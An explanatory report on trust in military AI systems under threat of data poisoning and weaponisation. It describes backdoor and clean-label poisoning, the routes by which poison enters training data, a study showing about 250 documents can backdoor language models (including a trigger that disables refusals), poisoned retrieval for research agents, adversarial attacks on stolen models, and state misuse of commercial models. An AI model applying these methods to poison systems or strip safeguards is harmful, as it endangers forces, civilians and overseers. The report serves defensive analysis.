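# Trust in military AI under the threat of data poisoning and weaponisation

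## What it means to trust a learned system in war

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from hand-written rules. Armed forces use such software to find vehicles in aerial imagery, recommend actions to commanders and answer staff questions in plain language. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore change how the system behaves. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a system learns from or looks up. Weaponisation means turning a learned system, or the data it depends on, into a means of attack against its owner or others. Commanders, buyers and operators have to decide how far to depend on software that an enemy may already have tampered with.

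### How a system learns from examples

To build software that recognises vehicles in drone imagery, for example, developers collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one "tank", "lorry" or "no vehicle". The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program runs a picture through the function, compares the output with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection until outputs and labels mostly agree. The developers hold back some labelled pictures, and the finished model's test score is the share of these it gets right. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. What the model has learned is spread across its parameters, so even its makers often cannot trace why it produced a given output, a condition called inscrutability.

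Learning from labels is called supervised learning. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes two alternatives. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, and rewards strengthen the ones that worked.

All of this needs examples, and armed forces are short of them. Balis and O'Neill point out that contact with an enemy is sporadic, whereas a bank's trading software handles real cases all day. Armed forces can partly make up for this shortage with simulation. ARTUµ, the program that ran the sensors and tactical navigation of an American U-2 spy plane in December 2020, had gone through more than a million simulated training runs in just over a month. A force can also fine-tune a model that someone else trained on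 general data, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of its own examples. Once the system is in service, the force can retrain it on fresh imagery from operations to keep up with new terrain or camouflage. Each of these steps lets in data or parameters that the force did not produce itself.

Vehicle recognition is a narrow task with a right answer. Decision-support systems, such as the Maven Smart System used by the US military, have the wider job of gathering and analysing data and recommending actions to commanders and analysts. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force embeds with units and builds tools on Maven and other platforms. One of its tools cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

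The most widely used learned system is the general chatbot, a model trained on large amounts of text. The Pentagon offers several through a platform named GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The platform began with Google's Gemini. At the end of August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it approved for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three million people have access. Such chatbots often look up documents as well as relying on their training. Staff Sgt. Star, an Army chatbot for recruiters, answers from a curated collection of approved guidance,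 so a false document in that collection could corrupt its answers without anyone altering the model.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are often confused in ordinary speech. Trust is an attitude. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, borrows a definition from management research in which a person trusts when they are willing to be vulnerable because they expect the other party to behave well. Reliance is a matter of conduct, so an operator relies on a system when they act on its output. A tired analyst with ninety seconds to spare may rely on software that they do not trust. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves trust.

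No single number captures that degree. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, sometimes in a forest and often in a sandy desert, unless the marine carrying it keeps clearing the breach. On this account, a weapon is reliable for a particular task and a particular user. The article also describes anti-radiation missiles, which dependably home in on the strongest radio source within their field of search and will therefore hit the wrong target if a civilian transmitter has the strongest signal.

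In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) borrows a distinction from psychological research between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that reliably found enemy vehicles and guided weapons into them, but took no account of nearby civilians, would merit performance trust but not moral trust.

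Justified trust is willingness to depend on a given system for a given task under a given threat, backed by evidence suited to both the task and the threat. The rifle example shows why the task matters, but the role of the threat needs more argument. The three best-known positions on trust in military AI differ widely in how well they account for it.

### Soldiers and autonomous weapons

In a 2018 article, "Trust but Verify", and an undated set of slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks discuss weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, adapt to changes in context and make their own plans. They distinguish two types of trust. Thin trust means knowing what the trustee will do, and it works in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why, which lets a person form sensible expectations in new conditions. Soldiers need only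 thin trust in a lorry, but they need thick trust in one another because no training covers everything that happens on a battlefield.

Soldiers struggle to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, because it can behave in new ways even in familiar settings. They also can't understand why it acts as they would with a person, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude that, for the near future at least, more autonomy brings less trust, and that existing training and procurement do nothing to fix this. They suggest three remedies and suspect that forces may need all of them: a specialist soldier who handles the weapon as a dog handler handles a dog, training the weapon together with its whole unit, and a new development and acquisition process through which everyone learns what the system is for.

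Wood replies that trust has never required seeing how the other party works, since people trust each other without it. Dog owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. The owners know their dogs well enough to sense when something is wrong. Wood would therefore recast the operator as a handler who knows the system through long use and is responsible for releasing it. A handler is also the first remedy on Roff and Danks's list, which narrows the disagreement to whether long acquaintance can replace an understanding of why the system acts as it does.

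A handler's feel for a learned system, like a dog handler's feel for a dog, can probably guard against ordinary faults, at least in part. The analogy is weaker against an enemy, because the enemy may have influenced the system's training. Dog handlers seldom face that risk. A handler's feel comes from the behaviour the system has shown so far, and a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a certain cue, does not change that behaviour until the cue appears.

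Institutions have made progress since 2018, though less than their documents suggest. The Dstl card reports that a British defence directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires suitably qualified staff, transparent design and assessment throughout a system's life. The card presents these as answers to Roff and Danks, but its version of their proposals leaves out the handler and the training with the unit. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes a centre that the Pentagon set up in 2023 to measure calibrated trust, meaning how closely people's reliance on a system matches its performance. But the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan remained incomplete in April, according to Government Accountability Office findings reported in Military Times'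 *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### Whether control should replace trust

In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi begin with the threat from an adversary and argue that trust in AI software that defends networks is unwarranted. They define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how the other party performs it. They recommend reliance instead, which they define as handing over a task while keeping some control, including the power to stop it. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than simply acting on an output, and could fairly be called "controlled reliance".

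They base their argument on trustworthiness, which they treat as a prediction from past behaviour together with a measure of what the truster stands to lose. Trust is unjustified if nobody can assess the probability of good behaviour, and they argue that nobody can do so for learned systems under attack. A clean record does not predict how a system will withstand the next attack, and it does not show that the system is free of dormant ones. Nobody can test every possible disturbance of the inputs, because even changes to an image too small for a person to notice can produce a confident error.

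So they ask for three controls, which they want national security and defence bodies to apply in full:

- Trusted suppliers should build the models in house and should collect, check and store the data themselves.
- Developers should train the models against simulated attacks.
- The supplier should keep a clone of the deployed system in controlled conditions, watch both around the clock and raise an alert when the two diverge.

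The clone would reveal tampering that happened after deployment, since only one of the two copies would have changed. A backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier copied it would be in both, and they would fail together if given the same input. Protection against such backdoors therefore depends on in-house development. General chatbots fit that requirement badly, because Taddeo and colleagues also want models developed specifically for the task at hand.

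The strongest objection is to treating trust and control as a choice. Balis and O'Neill hold that the two trade off by degrees, that absolute control is as rare as absolute trust, and that trusting too little can do as much harm as trusting too much. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, likewise treats them as different framings of one relationship, in which engineers ask how to make AI trustworthy and lawyers ask how humans can control it. Balis and O'Neill also note that missile defence and cyber defence work faster than the most experienced operators can respond, and a control that acts too late gives no protection. These objections weaken the claim that control can simply replace trust, but they do not affect the point a decision-maker most needs, which is that a system with a good record may still contain a dormant attack.

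### What the organisation adds

The thesis of Balis and O'Neill's RUSI paper is that sound data and interpretable models are important but cannot secure trust by themselves. They name five points at which people must have enough trust: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data that go in, the processing, the outputs, and the organisation around the system. They describe these as multiplicative, so zero trust at any point makes overall trust zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, five points at 0.9 each would yield about 0.59, but the paper gives no such scale, and the multiplication is best read as an analogy to a chain.

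When the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army restored it without changing the machine, by making its supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those it had packed. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) similarly found that American service members' trust in AI partners depends on regulatory oversight as well as on technical specifications and perceived effectiveness.

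But a programme can build trust without making the system any safer. Taddeo and colleagues criticise policies that seek to elicit users' trust on these grounds, and argue that they miss the underlying risk. The RUSI paper is partly open to this criticism, since its stated concern is the effective adoption of AI, though it also warns against habits of "trust and forget" and proposes a regime of continuing trustworthiness modelled on the continuing airworthiness of aircraft. Enthusiasts for organisational reform may also overlook that, under the paper's multiplication, no amount of leadership, training or familiarity makes up for data that deserve no trust.

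### What an enemy changes

Test scores are a good check on carelessness in a learned system, but they would do little against an attacker who had sabotaged it to fail in a particular case. Picking a parachute at random has the same limit, since it guards against careless packing but not against a saboteur who has cut the lines of one parachute and knows who will be wearing it.

Suppose that testers show a vehicle recogniser 3,000 pictures, drawn independently and at random from the kind of imagery it will meet in service, and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^3000. Testers ask how large p could be before a clean run becomes implausible, with 5% as the usual limit. Setting (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001. They can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate lies below about 0.1%. (As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number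 of trials.)

The result holds for inputs like those in the test. An enemy deliberately changes the conditions, but they may also change without one. For example, Balis and O'Neill cite a December 2021 *Defense One* report on an Air Force targeting AI. The report's headline contrasted a supposed success rate of 90% with a real one nearer 25%.

Suppose someone poisoned the training pictures so that the recogniser outputs "no vehicle" whenever a certain painted pattern is in view. The pattern is the trigger that sets off the backdoor, and no test picture contains it. A recogniser with the backdoor is as likely to pass all 3,000 trials as one without it, so the clean run is not evidence either way. Three million more error-free trials on the same kind of picture would lower the bound on p to about one in a million, but they still wouldn't show whether the recogniser has a backdoor.

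A little more arithmetic shows what this costs in the field. Let q be the share of enemy vehicles that carry the pattern and s the attack success rate, meaning the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor does what the attacker wanted. The recogniser then fails on enemy vehicles at a rate of

(1 − q)p + qs

In the test, q was zero, so the second term vanished. On the battlefield, the enemy sets q by choosing how many vehicles to paint. If p is 0.1% and s is, for illustration, 95%, painting one vehicle in ten raises the failure rate to about 9.6%, and painting all of them raises it to 95%. The tested figure of 0.1% is still correct for unpainted vehicles.

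An enemy can also exploit the gap without access to the training data. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks describes "passive hacking", in which the attacker changes the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. For example, pieces of tape can make a stop sign register as a speed limit. He expects that there will be some way to trick any such weapon and that adversaries will work hard to create the right conditions. He thinks the realistic aim is to make the trick take more effort than it is worth.

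Anyone who claims that trust in a system is justified therefore has to say what the enemy could have done to it. If the enemy can only paint their own vehicles, testers can learn a good deal by trying many odd paint schemes. If the enemy could have added pictures to the training set, changed the labels or handled the model on its way from the supplier, there are far too many possible triggers to try one by one. The buyer then needs evidence about the data and the model as well as the test score.

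## How training data is poisoned and how much poison it takes

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a system less accurate on all inputs. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), describes such attacks as comparatively easy to stage and effective against many kinds of model. The damage is also easy to notice, because the system does badly on ordinary test pictures. An army would not field a vehicle recogniser that scored 70% when it expected 95%, but it would lose months and might never learn that sabotage was the cause.

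A more careful attacker wants an error on one chosen target and normal behaviour everywhere else. Suppose the recogniser labels one type of air-defence vehicle "lorry" every time and is right about everything else. If that vehicle appears in 1% of the test pictures, the overall score falls by only one percentage point. Testers can still catch the error by scoring each type of vehicle separately. The target can also be a group of people. Hershkovitz gives the example of software that looks for online radicalisation and wrongly rates posts from one ethnic or religious minority as high-risk, while its overall accuracy stays the same.

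With a backdoor, even the separate scores look normal, because the error appears only when the trigger is present. In the simplest kind, everything that carries the trigger gets the same label, so a lorry, a tank and a launcher painted with the same pattern would all register as "no vehicle". The attacker can also give each type of object its own trigger and wrong label, which causes wider confusion.

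### Wrong labels and correct ones

The easiest way to poison labelled data is to change the labels. For example, an attacker might label pictures of tanks as lorries without altering the pictures. The attacker is relying on nobody checking the labels against the pictures, because anyone who did could see the mistake.

Correctly labelled poison, which researchers call "clean-label", removes that clue. It works because a model turns each picture into a list of numbers before assigning a label, and pictures with similar lists tend to get the same label. The attacker alters some lorry pictures, too slightly for a person to notice, until their lists resemble that of a particular tank. A labeller correctly labels these pictures "lorry". In training, the model then learns to label anything with such a list a lorry, including the tank. This takes more skill than changing labels, since the attacker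 needs a good idea of how the model will represent pictures.

The text used to train a chatbot usually has no labels to check. A language model learns by predicting the next word in each document, and whichever word comes next counts as the right answer, even if the document is false or strange.

Whatever the method, the attacker faces one problem nested inside another. They want to choose the poison that does the most harm, but the poison acts only through training, and the developers run the training for their own purpose, which is to make the model fit its data. To judge a batch of poison, the attacker first has to work out what model the developers would end up with. In symbols:

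choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to maximise A(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

Here C is the clean data, P is the poison, and k is the largest number of examples the attacker can place. The model's parameters are θ, L is its error on the training data, and A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. If the attacker wants to degrade the model generally, A is the error rate on ordinary inputs. For a backdoor, A is the attack success rate minus a penalty for any loss of ordinary accuracy that might reveal the attack.

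In 2018, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues tackled a version of this problem in a laboratory study of a model that predicts how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs. According to Hershkovitz, their poison changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of about 93%. Their model was a linear regression, which is quick to refit. A large neural network would need another expensive training run for each trial batch of poison, so an attacker has good reason to skip the optimisation. The backdoor experiments described below do this and simply pair the trigger with the desired output many times.

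The defender should care most about k, the amount of poison the attacker needs. A large training set gives protection through dilution only if k grows with the amount of clean data.

### Where the poison gets in

Chatbot developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to exploit this. Developers train on copies of Wikipedia's text that the site releases periodically, and a false edit made shortly before a copy is taken stays in that copy even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses. When a domain's registration lapses, a new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses, and the list doesn't record the change. Hershkovitz reports that timed edits could reach at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents and that buying lapsed domains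 could poison 0.01% of an image dataset for about $60.

Armed forces can also take in the same material indirectly, through shared datasets and pretrained models. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that forces are adopting both because developing military software without them takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible. A force that fine-tunes a pretrained model may inherit a backdoor from it. Anyone who controls the model file can alter its parameters directly, so there may be no poisoned data to find. Impostors can also upload models under names close to those of trusted ones. Hershkovitz gives the example of "GPT-J-unofficial", which imitates "GPT-J".

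Labels often come from contractors or crowds of online workers. Hershkovitz infers that a model's behaviour could change significantly if only 3% to 5% of labellers worked together against it, and cites research on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. The inference is plausible, but the research doesn't establish it, because careless mistakes partly cancel out while coordinated ones all push the model in the same direction. A measure of carelessness therefore can't show how many coordinated mistakes it would take to change a model's behaviour.

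Insiders can poison training data more directly than outsiders, and restricting outside access does not stop them. An employee or contractor with access to the data can insert a few examples tailored to the model and the mission, or tamper with the software that cleans the data before training. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a rival or a foreign intelligence service, who make subtle changes that last.

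An enemy can also poison data without using a computer, because in wartime it controls much of what drones and satellites film. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could fix patches to buildings or vehicles that it expects the other side to record. The other side's analysts would still label the images, so the poison would mostly be correctly labelled, unless a decoy was good enough to fool them too. Liezenga and colleagues added their own patches digitally, and they say it is still unclear whether physical ones would have the same effect.

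A system that is retrained in service can still be poisoned by these routes after it has passed its tests. The best-known civilian example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. After its launch in March 2016, a coordinated group fed it abuse, and within 16 hours it was posting racist material and Holocaust denial, so Microsoft shut it down. Tay's failure was obvious, but a recogniser that retrained every month on fresh drone footage might get worse slowly enough for its operators to blame the terrain. Detection is harder still in federated learning, where many vehicles or units each train a copy of the model and send only their parameter changes to a central server, because the server's operators cannot inspect the data behind a malicious update.

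An attacker can also poison the documents that a system looks up when it answers, without changing the model. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this on three civilian research agents, which are chatbots that can search for data, download them and run an analysis unaided. For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they altered a genuine dataset to support a false conclusion and put the altered version where the agents' searches would find it. They used private repositories disguised as public ones so that no false data reached the open internet. The prompts did not mention any dataset.

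The agents retrieved the poisoned data in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.56% of all runs, the final report presented the false finding with no caveat, and agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. More critical prompts made the attack succeed less often but did not help the agents recognise it. Some agents that had found both versions questioned the methods behind the genuine one. A structured audit of where each dataset came from cut the attack's rate of full success to zero.

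Anyone could have uploaded data to the kinds of repository these agents searched. A chatbot like the Army's Staff Sgt. Star, which answers from a curated collection, can be poisoned only by people who can get a document into that collection. Such poison is also easier to remove, because deleting the document is enough unless someone has already used it or the chatbot's answers to train another model.

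### How many documents it takes

Earlier research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, measured poison as a share of the data. In one study, the attacker controlled 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, larger models are safer because they train on more data and the attacker needs more poisoned documents.

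Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier work had found most efficient. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data quantity. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data for each combination, and ran every version three times with different random seeds.

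Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team intended these documents to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise write normally. To test this, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the resulting text. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

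The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text (C in the formula above), but the same number of poisoned documents (k) worked about as well on it.

This makes the Wikipedia poisoning risk described by Carlini and colleagues look more serious than it did in 2023. Souly and colleagues cite the 6.5% figure as an upper limit, whereas Hershkovitz gives it as a minimum. They estimate that the poisoned text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common collection of training text. A thousandth of that share would still be larger than the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

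To test whether the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data, the team took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. The attack needed somewhat more examples when many of them fell in the same training step, so the team suspected that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate steps.

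The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous backdoor. The team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words followed them. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. Without the trigger, the Llama model behaved normally, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests. These fine-tuning results probably matter most to an armed force, because fine-tuning is the stage it is most likely to run itself. It is less clear how easily an enemy could poison the data used. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply it, but that researchers have studied this route less than the public web.

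The team says it has not demonstrated a complete attack. The pretraining backdoors produced only gibberish or a change of language, and behaviour more useful to an attacker, such as bad advice in particular circumstances, might take more poison. At least 1,700 further training steps on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been inserted. Developers also train chatbots further after pretraining to make them helpful and safe, and the team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive that. Hershkovitz therefore overstates the evidence by writing that a few hundred samples can implant backdoors that persist through fine-tuning and later use. Applying the figure of 250 to models far larger than 13 billion parameters is also an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because the number held steady over a twentyfold range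 of sizes.

### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues got a much less alarming result with software that finds vehicles in pictures. They collected 1,456 images from public sources, containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They adapted a published attack, BadDet, which adds a small square patch to some of the training images and changes the labels in those images to a single class, here "military truck". If the attack works, the trained detector will report military trucks whenever the patch is in the picture. They tested it on two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, by fine-tuning pretrained models on the poisoned images.

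The table shows the highest attack success rate at each level of poisoning. The F1 score combines the share of a detector's answers that are right with the share of objects it finds. Both detectors had F1 scores above 94% on clean images before the attack.

| Training images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 score on clean images | Detector and patch width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% | YOLOv10, 30 pixels |
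| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% | YOLOv10, 10 pixels |
| 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% | YOLOv3, 50 pixels |

Even these figures overstate how well the attack worked. In many cases, the poisoned detectors mistook objects for military trucks at least as often when there was no patch in the picture, because training on so many wrong labels had made them bad at telling vehicles apart. A backdoor is useful only if its attack success rate is much higher than the error rate without the trigger. If the two are equal, the enemy gains nothing by painting its vehicles, and an ordinary test will expose the damage. The attack was therefore closer to general degradation than to a backdoor. Readers need the error rate without the trigger to interpret an attack success rate.

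Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, which screens training images for patches. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patches badly. AutoDetect slides a small window across the image, finds the spot with the largest rebuilding error and flags the image if that error is unusually high compared with clean images. It scored 0.941 on the military images, which is the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing would score 0.5. The two existing methods the team tested on the same images scored 0.902 and 0.538.

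AutoDetect works best when the patch is the same size as its window, which was 25 pixels wide in the main tests. It scored 0.503 on 10-pixel patches in a large civilian dataset. Liezenga and colleagues question whether patches that small can poison a detector well enough to matter, yet their highest success rate at 30% poisoning came from a 10-pixel patch. AutoDetect also needs some clean images for comparison, although 99 were enough for the military dataset. Because it analyses only images, it can't detect a wrong label on an unaltered image.

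A bigger obstacle is that poisoned pictures would probably be much rarer in practice than in the team's tests, where they made up half the total. Suppose 250 pictures in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned, and a screening tool catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned pictures and nearly 5,000 clean ones, so someone would have to examine about 22 pictures for every poisoned one they found. A small team of analysts could manage that for 100,000 pictures, but the developers of a general model could not do it for billions.

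### Why the two results differ

The two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned examples, although these made up 0.00016% of the data in one and 20% or more in the other. Much of the difference in share comes from the size of the datasets. The military set has only 1,456 images, so 20% of it is at most 291 images and 40% at most 582, and fewer in practice because some of the images went into the test set. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 and 500 documents.

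The small dataset also explains why the poisoned detectors did so badly on clean images. A few hundred wrong labels seriously damage a set this small, but they would be hard to notice among a million correct ones.

Similar numbers of poisoned samples worked reliably in one case and only weakly in the other, most likely because the detector's wrong labels conflict with its correct ones. One picture shows a tank labelled as a truck, and another shows a similar tank labelled correctly. Unless the detector picks up on the patch, it can only learn to confuse the two vehicles. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents don't conflict with the clean text, because the trigger phrase never occurs there. The phrase is also an unmistakable cue, and hundreds of tokens of gibberish follow it in every poisoned document, all reinforcing the same association. The patch is small and partly transparent, and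 for the attack to work, the detector must give it more weight than the visible shape of a whole vehicle elsewhere in the picture.

Neither team tested these explanations. A test could keep the number of poisoned pictures at, say, 300 while enlarging the clean set from 1,000 to 100,000. If ordinary accuracy recovered and the attack still worked, vehicle detectors would be about as vulnerable as language models. Until this is tested, buyers should be wary of a supplier who argues that an enemy would need to control a fifth of the training data. Liezenga and colleagues call poisoning attacks on object detectors "underdeveloped". They warn that stealthier attacks with correct labels, which already work on software that gives each picture a single label, would be much more dangerous if adapted to object detectors.

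### The record outside the laboratory

The Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation with more than 180 fraudulent news sites, is the most prominent case of suspected poisoning by a state-linked group. Hershkovitz draws on investigations of the network by the French agency Viginum and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Investigators found over 1,900 links to it across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, nearly four fifths of them in the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions.

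The 1,900 links show only that the network's material was where developers' software could collect it. Hershkovitz goes further and concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", partly because ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warning when people asked about the material. But a chatbot that repeats the material may have looked it up when asked, rather than learned it in training. To prove that training was the cause, someone would have to find the material in a training set and show that a model trained without it answers differently. The number of links also cannot be compared with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, because those documents all taught a single response to a single trigger.

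Hershkovitz presents Pravda as one of four prominent real-world cases. Another is Tay, which did fail in public. In the other two, Carlini and colleagues' work on web datasets and the warfarin study, researchers showed what an attacker could do, and no patient received a wrong dose of warfarin.

None of the four involves a military system. Hershkovitz's chapter on defence describes possible effects of poisoning, such as missed enemy forces and attacks on friendly troops, but names no weapon, sensor or decision aid that an enemy has poisoned. Its most concrete example is a doctored stop sign. Danks calls this kind of trick passive hacking, and it involves no tampering with training data.

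The lack of a named case is weak evidence about how often poisoning happens. A force that discovered a backdoor in a targeting system would have good reason to keep it secret, and a dormant backdoor causes no failures to investigate until its trigger appears. Hershkovitz adds that poisoned forecasts of supply or maintenance needs would look like ordinary drift. But secrecy isn't evidence that poisoning is common.

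## How learned systems and their data are used as weapons

Data poisoning is one of several ways to turn a learned system into a weapon. An enemy can also steal a model and search it for weaknesses, use a commercial model to plan attacks, or plant instructions where an AI agent will read them. The use of commercial models is the best documented publicly, mainly because suppliers can see what their customers do. There is least public evidence about enemies making a targeting or surveillance system fail at a chosen moment, which is what a commander has most reason to fear. Even so, a US Army lawyer has argued that the United States should cause such failures in its rivals' systems.

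### Failure at a chosen moment

An enemy who wants a vehicle recogniser to miss one column of tanks can plant a backdoor or alter the scene on the day. Planting a backdoor requires access to the training data or the model, perhaps years before the battle. The enemy also has to guess which system the other side will use in that battle, and later training may weaken the backdoor. Altering the scene takes only paint, tape or decoys, as in Danks's passive hacking. But a draft chapter on the website drsezzer points out that such tricks require knowledge of how the model works, and an attacker without that knowledge may get only one try.

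Whether sabotage or an ordinary error causes the system to miss a vehicle, the operator sees an empty road. An investigator could distinguish the two only by collecting many misses, finding out what had really been there and noticing that the missed vehicles all carried the same marking. Sabotage of a decision-support system is even harder to recognise. According to Hershkovitz's INSS primer, poisoned data may later distort an assessment or recommendation, and staff can blame a poor recommendation on many other things.

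The evidence for this kind of attack comes from laboratories. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) acknowledges it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoning in its own systems. It also says the UK AI Security Institute has published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. However, the institute's 250-document study does not show this, because the researchers trained the models themselves and added the poisoned documents.

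### Stolen and copied models

A copy of the model makes the enemy's work much easier. An attacker who has the parameters can run training in reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting a picture to increase the error:

choose δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, to maximise L(θ; x + δ, y)

Here x is a picture of a tank, y is the label "tank", θ stands for the stolen parameters and L is the model's error. The limit ε keeps the change δ small enough for people to overlook. For a paint scheme, the attacker would limit the change to one part of the vehicle instead. Finding δ is far simpler than choosing poison, because θ stays fixed and the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model. They can also try thousands of patterns without the model's owner seeing the failures. Danks hoped to make such tricks take more effort than they are worth, but a stolen copy of the model removes much of that effort.

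Attackers can get a copy of a trained model by breaking into the developer's network or by capturing a drone that carries it. The drsezzer chapter notes that a finished model is usually a smaller file than its training data and so is easier to smuggle out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a theft that could lead to such an attack. A group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage used Claude, the company's AI model, against Ukrainian and European governments and drone manufacturers. The group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not report that the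 group found a way to blind the drone, but the kit would help it look for one, and the list of suppliers shows where someone might tamper with a later version. A unit flying the drones might never hear of such a break-in, even if the manufacturer discovers it.

When a model runs as an online service, an attacker can copy it without stealing its files. The attacker sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, sent through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also says the copies lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic is accusing competitors, based on records that outsiders can't inspect, but the episode does show that the victim of such copying sees a flood of traffic from customers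 who turn out not to exist.

A military recognition system that only its own operators can use is much less exposed, unless the enemy captures one and can test it freely to build a copy. The copy need not be perfect, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

### Commercial models in enemy hands

An enemy can use a commercial model with only an account and a plausible cover story. The victim sees a break-in or an accurate strike, but no evidence that a model helped. Such use gives more groups the skill to attack the victim's systems, though it does not in itself make those systems less trustworthy.

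In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

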